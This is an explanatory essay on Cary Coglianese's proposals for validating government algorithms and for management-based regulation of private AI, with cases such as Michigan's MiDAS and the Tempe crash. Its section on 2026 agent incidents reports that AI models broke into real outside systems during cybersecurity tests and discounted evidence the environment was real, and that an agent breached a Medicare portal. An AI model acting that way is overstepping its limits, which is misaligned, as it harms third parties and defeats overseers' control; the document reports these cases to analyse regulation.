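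The agency then has to validate the algorithm, first on past cases and then, preferably, in a pilot alongside human officials. Coglianese recommends another evaluation soon after the switch, before the agency has permanently lost the staff who knew how to do the work.

The last step is to consider the risk of lawsuits and public opposition, which depends on the stakes and on how much the algorithm decides. An algorithm may supply one input to an official's decision, set a default that an official can override, or make the final decision. A chatbot that resets employees' passwords can run by itself with little risk, while software that makes final decisions on valuable licenses is likely to draw lawsuits. Greater accuracy is also worth the most in high-stakes decisions, so Coglianese does not conclude that agencies should keep algorithms out of them.

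*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe 2024) discusses people's tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. An agency could therefore face public opposition to an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

*Assessing Automated Administration* covers much of the same material for public administrators. In it, Coglianese and Lai treat money, skilled staff and computing capacity as a separate precondition. They also pay more attention to how an agency justifies its choice to courts, legislators and the public. They advise agencies to publish their validation data, consider outside audits, and be wary of contractors' sales pitches, because people will blame the agency if the system fails.

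The framework's main weakness is that it compares an algorithm with the current human process, and an algorithm that beats that process might not beat an improved one. Coglianese describes a one-page surgical checklist from the World Health Organization that significantly reduced deaths and complications. Clearer guidance or a second review might likewise make a disability agency's judges more consistent, at less cost and risk than automation. Officials should include such improvements in the comparison.

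### What ACUS took from the report

The clearest evidence of influence is in ACUS's *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). ACUS says it drew on two commissioned reports, which it identifies in a footnote as Coglianese's and the Stanford and New York University study of federal AI uses. The advice to benchmark AI against the status quo closely matches Coglianese's, but ACUS does not attribute individual passages to either report.

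ACUS allows a broader comparison than Coglianese does. It says an agency may also benchmark a system against "some hypothetical state of affairs," which could include a reformed human process. It adds that agencies may want to avoid AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for instance if people would find the system inhumane.

Coglianese's report has a much weaker link to ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), which cites it once, in a footnote supporting the observation that AI has made substantial inroads in enforcement. ACUS commissioned a separate report on the subject from Michael Karanicolas and also relied on Statement #20, so Coglianese's influence on the advice is at most indirect. The 2024 document also mentions other ACUS recommendations on using algorithms to review old rules, manage public comments and give the public legal guidance, but does not connect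 them to Coglianese's report.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and could rule that the claimant had committed fraud if they did not answer. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

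The agency later reviewed the findings up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and the agency concluded that 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. An earlier review, limited to 22,427 automated findings, had put the error rate at 93%.

MiDAS fails Coglianese's criteria at almost every stage. Fraud requires intent, but a discrepancy in the records looks the same whether the claimant lied or an employer entered the wrong date, so the software was designed for the wrong goal. It also made final decisions when the stakes were high, which is the riskiest combination in the framework. A pilot would have exposed the problem almost immediately, because at an error rate of 85%, an official who checked 20 random findings by hand would have expected to find 17 mistakes.

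The case provides little evidence about the accuracy of machine learning, because MiDAS mostly applied rules that people had written. It also doesn't allow a clean comparison with human judgment. Staff in the second group of cases worked with the system's output, so the 44% rate does not show how well they would have done alone. MiDAS is better evidence that testing matters, and that an agency can skip it when the only guidance is voluntary.

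### Four other proposals

In *Antitrust by Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai predict that digital markets will become so complex that antitrust authorities will need machine learning to oversee them. Software could search large volumes of pricing data for signs of collusion. The main objection is based on Coglianese's own preconditions. Proven violations are relatively rare and differ from one another, so an algorithm has few good examples to learn from. It may also have trouble distinguishing an illegal agreement from competitors' independent responses to the same costs.

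Coglianese (2020) argues in *Deploying Machine Learning for a Sustainable Future* that environmental agencies need machine learning because they face more problems with less money. Hino, Benami and Brooks estimated that it could help inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. But a model trained on past inspections has the most data on places inspectors have already visited. If the agency sends inspectors only where the model predicts violations, it may keep missing polluters elsewhere, and companies with low risk scores may realize that inspectors are unlikely to visit. Some random inspections would reduce both problems.

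In *Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy* (2018), Coglianese observes that businesses increasingly use data to tailor products and prices to individual customers, while government still relies heavily on general rules. He wants regulators to develop similar analytical abilities so that they can keep up, but acknowledges that agencies struggle to hire the people this would take. Regulators would also need much more commercial and personal data, which creates privacy risks even if they use it well.

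In *Moving Toward Personalized Law* (2022), Coglianese responds to a proposal by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat to replace some general rules with rules tailored to individuals. For example, a single speed limit is too strict for some drivers and too lenient for others, and an algorithm could set a different limit for each driver. Coglianese sees potential for greater precision, but people may regard different rules for different people as a violation of equality before the law. They would also find it harder to know what the law requires of them, or to tell whether the government had treated them fairly.

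### Contracts and the White House rules

An agency that buys its software may be unable to follow the framework if the vendor refuses to share the necessary information. In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), Coglianese and Erik Lampmann propose that the agency negotiate disclosure before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract can specify what the vendor may keep as a trade secret and what it must disclose about the system's design, data and test results. It can also require audits or an impact statement, set privacy and security standards, and give the public a role in development.

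Agencies can use this approach without waiting for new legislation and can tailor the terms to each system. In Statement #20, ACUS similarly advised agencies not to buy proprietary AI unless people inside and outside the agency will have adequate access to information about it. But an agency with little technical expertise may not know what to ask for, and a small one may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. Someone like Dana would usually have no right to enforce the contract, so the agency would have to be willing to enforce it against its own supplier.

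OMB also regulates how agencies use and buy AI. Its 2024 memorandum on use, M-24-10, applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. According to ACUS's summary of the provisions on rights, agencies had to consult the public, assess data quality, mitigate discrimination, notify people about the AI, monitor it, and offer human consideration of adverse decisions. A companion memorandum, M-24-18, addressed these concerns in purchasing.

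In April 2025 OMB replaced both. M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements. The testing and monitoring rules are close to what Coglianese recommends, but unlike his framework, they are binding on agencies. OMB dropped the separate requirement to mitigate algorithmic discrimination, although agencies must still assess effects on civil rights. If the clinic patients in the invented example mostly belonged to one racial group, the agency's chance of noticing their higher error rate would depend more on how thorough that assessment was.

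Under the purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, agencies are to negotiate over data and intellectual property rights, avoid dependence on a single vendor, and stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Contracts should also let agencies test and monitor what they buy, which gives them much of the access Coglianese and Lampmann wanted for them. The memorandum does less for the public, since it mainly protects the government as a customer.

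In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which added rules for buying large language models. Agencies must obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a general description of the model. Those documents would not show how often the model is wrong about a disability agency's claimants, so the agency would still need to test that itself.

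## Management-based regulation of private AI

A government agency that buys AI can write its requirements into the contract. The government usually has no contract with a private firm that builds or uses AI to serve its own customers, so it has to regulate the firm instead. Coglianese thinks the law should mainly require firms to find and manage the risks themselves, under outside supervision, with few fixed rules about the technology, because AI is too varied for one set of rules.

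### Heterogeneity and multifunctional AI

In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023) thinks the variety of AI's uses, which he calls heterogeneity, matters more to regulators than its opacity or autonomy. Hospitals use machine learning to detect cancer, credit card companies use it to catch fraud, and political campaigns use it to place advertisements. A rule written for one of these uses would make little sense for the others.

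In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, distinguish three kinds of heterogeneity in AI. Design heterogeneity means differences in the models' structure, training and data. Use heterogeneity is the range of tasks people give the models. Problem heterogeneity is the range of harms that follow, such as a misread scan, a car crash or a made-up court case in a legal brief.

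The uses of AI have become more varied because of multifunctional AI, which one user can put to many purposes its developer did not foresee. Software that only looks for tumors has one function, so a regulator can describe what good performance would be. Coglianese and Crum compare a large language model to a Swiss army knife, although the model has no fixed number of uses.

In his 2023 essay, Coglianese also argued against a single AI regulator, which Representative Ted Lieu had proposed, because AI is so varied. An agency that oversees algorithmic stock trading has to understand financial markets, and one that oversees self-driving cars has to understand cars. Existing agencies had already started overseeing AI. The federal highway safety agency, for example, had ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Coglianese acknowledged that some problems, such as the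 effects of social media algorithms, had escaped serious oversight, and he favored assigning them to an existing agency or a new specialized one.

This argument is persuasive for AI inside a car or a medical device, but less so for a general-purpose model, because a defect in the model can affect every industry that uses it, and no industry's regulator is responsible for the developer. Coglianese acknowledges that a central body could support the other agencies with expertise.

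### Five strategies compared

Coglianese and Crum describe a restaurant that uses a foundation model, a broadly trained model such as the one behind ChatGPT, to take orders. The restaurant then lets the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. The example helps explain why they rate five regulatory strategies differently.

**Prescriptive rules** specify the design or action a firm must adopt, such as which kinds of algorithm a developer may use. To prevent a wrong answer about peanuts, a regulator would have to foresee that restaurants would use the model and that customers would ask about allergies, and predict which part of the design would cause the mistake. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) gives the example of a ban on racial variables, which would not stop a model from discriminating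 by zip code and could keep developers from finding the bias.

The argument works best against rules about a model's internal design, because rules about a firm's conduct often require much less foresight. For example, a regulator could require a company to have an outside laboratory test a model before releasing it, even if the regulator doesn't know how restaurants will use it.

**Performance standards** require a measurable result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. They suit narrow tasks. Coglianese and Crum, for example, would expect an AI-assisted brake to pass the same test as any other brake. A regulator could also require the restaurant's system to get 99% of orders right, but a system could pass that test and still give dangerous advice about allergies. Regulators can set these standards only for problems they have identified and can measure, and Coglianese doubts that they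 can yet measure qualities such as fairness. Even a safety standard requires someone to decide how much safety is enough.

**Disclosure** can mean telling customers that they are dealing with AI, or publishing how well it performs. Published results could help buyers compare products and could push developers to improve. But developers can tune a model to do well on the published tests, and most consumers would struggle to understand the "model cards" that AI companies now issue.

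**Liability after harm** doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. The customer who has an allergic reaction can sue, but must work out whether to blame the developer, the restaurant or a company that adapted the model, and then prove that the defendant caused the injury. This uncertainty weakens the incentive to take care beforehand, while very strict liability could discourage useful products. Coglianese and Crum still want liability to be used alongside other tools.

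Management-based regulation would require an AI developer to find out how people use its model, look for possible harms, act on what it finds and keep records. The developer might then discover a problem, such as one involving allergies, before a regulator had thought of it. Coglianese and Crum call this "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped" to handle the variety of foundation models, though they would combine it with other strategies.

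They reach that conclusion largely by elimination, and one of the problems they find in performance standards also affects the approach they choose. If nobody can say how much harm is acceptable, an auditor will have trouble judging whether a firm's plan is working. Coglianese and Lazer had already noted in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that the meaning of "good management" is often ambiguous.

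### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum prefer the metaphor of a leash to the "guardrails" that politicians often call for on AI. A highway guardrail stays in one place and works without anyone watching it, whereas a leash lets a dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds it. In their proposal, the firm's managers and engineers hold the leash by supervising its AI, and the regulator checks that they do.

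A firm would have to describe what its AI is for and how people currently use it, and identify how it could fail and whom it could harm. It would then set up procedures to reduce those risks, test whether the procedures work, and revise them. The law could require particular practices, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It could also require channels for users to report harm after release. The firm would document all this and might have to open its records, including information about training, to a regulator or an outside auditor.

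*When the duty should apply* depends on the tool and where people use it. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether the law would regulate a human doing the same task. If it would, they presume that the duty should apply to the AI too. If not, they would ask what new risk the AI adds and what the worst outcome could be. A streaming service might lose a subscriber over a bad movie recommendation, while a robotic pizza delivery car could hit someone. They would also weigh the costs and benefits of regulating, and compare the AI's mistakes with those people already make, as Coglianese recommends for government algorithms.

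The duty should be stricter for tools that can do more harm, have a wider range of uses or have caused trouble before. For example, if developers know that a particular training method makes models leak sensitive information, the regulator could demand more frequent monitoring or publication of test results. At the strictest level, the regulator would have to approve the firm's plan.

Coglianese and Crum still accept fixed rules where the problem and the remedy are both clear. In their example, a regulation could require a chatbot to respond with information about a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. The developer would continue to look for risks that no rule covers.

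#### The Arizona crash

One night in March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the street. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not consistently classify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or an unknown object, or predict whether she would cross the car's path. The human backup driver was allegedly watching television on a phone.

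Coglianese and Crum suggest that if the law had required a regulator or outside auditor to review the company's plan, the reviewer might have asked for more testing at night, which could have prevented the crash. The distracted driver may be a better example for them, since the company was relying on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, and any serious plan would have covered what happens when the driver stops paying attention. But a regulator could also have addressed this with a fixed rule requiring a camera that monitors the driver. The crash is good evidence for some kind of outside review, but weaker evidence that management duties work better than fixed rules.

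### Evidence from pollution and food safety

During the 1990s, 14 states passed laws that required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared plants covered by such laws with those that were not, using several years of data on just over 31,000 plants. Covered plants reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that Bennear put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds in a related book chapter. Without a baseline, that figure does not show the proportional reduction. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also uses differences in when states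 adopted their programs, and finds strong evidence that the programs can affect pollution.

The other main study concerns fruit and vegetable juice. The FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001) rule requires juice processors to identify where contamination could occur and set up controls to prevent it. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) analyzed illness data from 1998 to 2008 using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favorably with its costs.

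Both studies measured real outcomes rather than counting how many plans firms had written. They show that management-based regulation can work, but several differences make it hard to predict how well it would work for AI:

- **Outcomes.** Researchers could count pounds of chemicals and cases of illness. AI has no common measure of harm, which is one of Coglianese's reasons for doubting performance standards.
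- **The juice rule was a hybrid.** It also required processors to reduce the most relevant microbe 100,000-fold, which is a performance standard. And under the rule, as NC State Extension's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)* explains, juice counts as adulterated if the processor has no proper safety plan or does not carry it out.
- **Incentives.** Coglianese and Nash explain that planning often works because managers discover changes that help both the environment and their profits. An AI developer that finds a mistake annoying its customers has a similar reason to fix it. A developer that finds a danger to outsiders may have to delay a profitable product.
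- **Rare disasters.** Average results across thousands of plants provide little guidance about a single catastrophic failure at one of a few leading AI developers.

Coglianese was more cautious about the strategy in the mid-2000s. He and Jennifer Nash, then his colleague at Harvard, reviewed Bennear's work alongside other studies with weaker results. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those whose customers had made them adopt environmental management systems reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills, but no significant difference in other areas. A voluntary program for metal finishers attracted more than 300 firms, but many of their improvements predated it. Coglianese and Nash concluded that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make management-based strategies "the mainstay" of environmental protection.

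By January 2024, Coglianese was arguing in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that AI is so varied that management-based regulation is necessary. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator can measure and limit a smokestack's emissions but often cannot do the equivalent for a language model. But his confidence in management-based regulation of AI therefore comes more from the weakness of the alternatives than from the strategy's own record.

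### Objections and replies

Under management-based regulation, a firm can write a plan, hold the required meetings and file the paperwork without changing anything important. Coglianese acknowledged in 2023 that evidence of long-term success was less clear, and that the duties could turn into "rote paperwork exercises" even at firms that took them seriously at first. Several participants at the conference behind his paper with Nash doubted that planning alone would ever lead firms to make large investments. The same doubt applies to an AI company under pressure from competitors, because if the law only requires it to consider a risk, the company still decides whether the risk is worth taking.

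Regulators also know less about firms' products than the firms do, which Coglianese treats as a reason to make firms do the analysis. But agency staff must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one that is well written, and a firm that knows more than its auditor can choose which tests to run and which risks to emphasize.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski makes a broader criticism of AI risk regulation in general. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she accepts that regulating risk suits AI in many ways, because AI can harm many people at once and individual victims may struggle to prove the cause in court. But Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that this approach handles disputed or unquantifiable harms badly and gives the public few opportunities to take part. She also thinks policymakers have neglected stronger tools, including conditional licensing,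 liability and product design requirements. In a passage quoted by the AI company Imbue, she calls the current approach "light-touch law" and suggests looking at health and financial law, which she thinks take risks more seriously. Her article came out before Coglianese and Crum's, but her criticism still applies to their approach, which lets the firm make the first judgment about which harms matter.

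In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) objects instead that firms can manage only the risks they can identify. Nobody, Howell argues, can know in advance everything that generative AI will do once millions of people use it. Howell regards some harm as inevitable and favors rules for specific uses over general ones.

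The objection is most serious when a single failure could be catastrophic. Coglianese and Crum want firms to plan, act, check the results and adjust. That works for a chatbot that gives rude answers, because the firm can learn from complaints, but much less well if the first failure kills thousands of people. For risks like that, critics can reasonably argue that a developer should have to prove its system safe before getting a license, or that the government should ban some systems.

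Coglianese and Crum propose auditing as their main reply to the charge that firms would comply only on paper. They agree that firms may go "through the motions" if nobody checks, so they want regulators or third parties to examine both the plans and what firms do with them, with emergency audits if a dangerous defect appears. They also say regulators will need more money and highly skilled staff. The answer is sensible, but it makes the proposal depend on expertise that regulators currently lack.

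They argue that outlawing foundation models would be like outlawing knives, because society would lose too many benefits. This argument does not rebut a narrower proposal to license only the most powerful models. Their strictest leash, in which a regulator approves the firm's plan, is close to a license if the firm cannot proceed without approval. They mention this option only briefly and do not say which models should need approval.

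### The 2026 agent incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Google confirmed a similar incident, and so did Meta, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

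These incidents support Coglianese and Crum's call for human oversight at every stage, including training and testing. The harm occurred during testing, so a safety standard for finished products would have applied too late to prevent it. The misconfiguration was also the kind of mistake that a company's own engineers are best placed to find.

However, these companies already tested their models for dangerous abilities, and their internal precautions failed. The full proposal was not tested here because it would add mandatory outside audits, but an auditor who reviews documents once a year could easily miss one wrong network setting. It might be more useful to have a fixed rule that someone independent of the test team must confirm, before any dangerous test, that the system cannot reach the outside world. A regulator could write that rule without understanding how the model works. Now that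 several companies have had similar failures, the rule would also fit Coglianese and Crum's exception for problems with an obvious remedy.

Licensing would let a regulator stop a company's tests until the company fixed the problem, though the regulator might also have missed the wrong setting. Prompt reporting is a simpler need. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Coglianese and Crum suggest a mandatory central system for reporting AI incidents, but it would need a fixed deadline to prevent such a delay.

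### Management duties in European and American policy

The European Union's AI Act combines leashes and guardrails. Article 9 requires risk management for high-risk AI as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, manage them, and watch for new ones after release. Coglianese and Crum regard this as management-based regulation. They classify the Act's bans on certain uses, such as social scoring by governments, as guardrails. They also put its standard for the statistical properties of training data in that category.

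The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks." They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. As *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) explains, the Act presumes such risks when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is easier to apply than Coglianese and Crum's question about the worst possible outcome, but it measures the amount of computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is.

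The 2026 incidents may show how far these duties reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would not cover the stage at which the harm occurred.

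The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for risk management of foundation models, including protecting the training process from cyberattack. Coglianese and Crum saw the order as containing the core of a management-based approach, but noted that it never directly imposed binding requirements on AI firms. President Trump revoked the order. In December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a state that imposed management duties could face a federal lawsuit.

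The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, also has a risk management framework. Coglianese wrote in 2023 that it had all the hallmarks of a management-based approach, but firms are free to ignore it. His research with Nash on a voluntary program at the Environmental Protection Agency gives reason to expect little from a voluntary framework. According to a review in Jotwell, the agency could never show that facilities in the program had better environmental results than those outside it.
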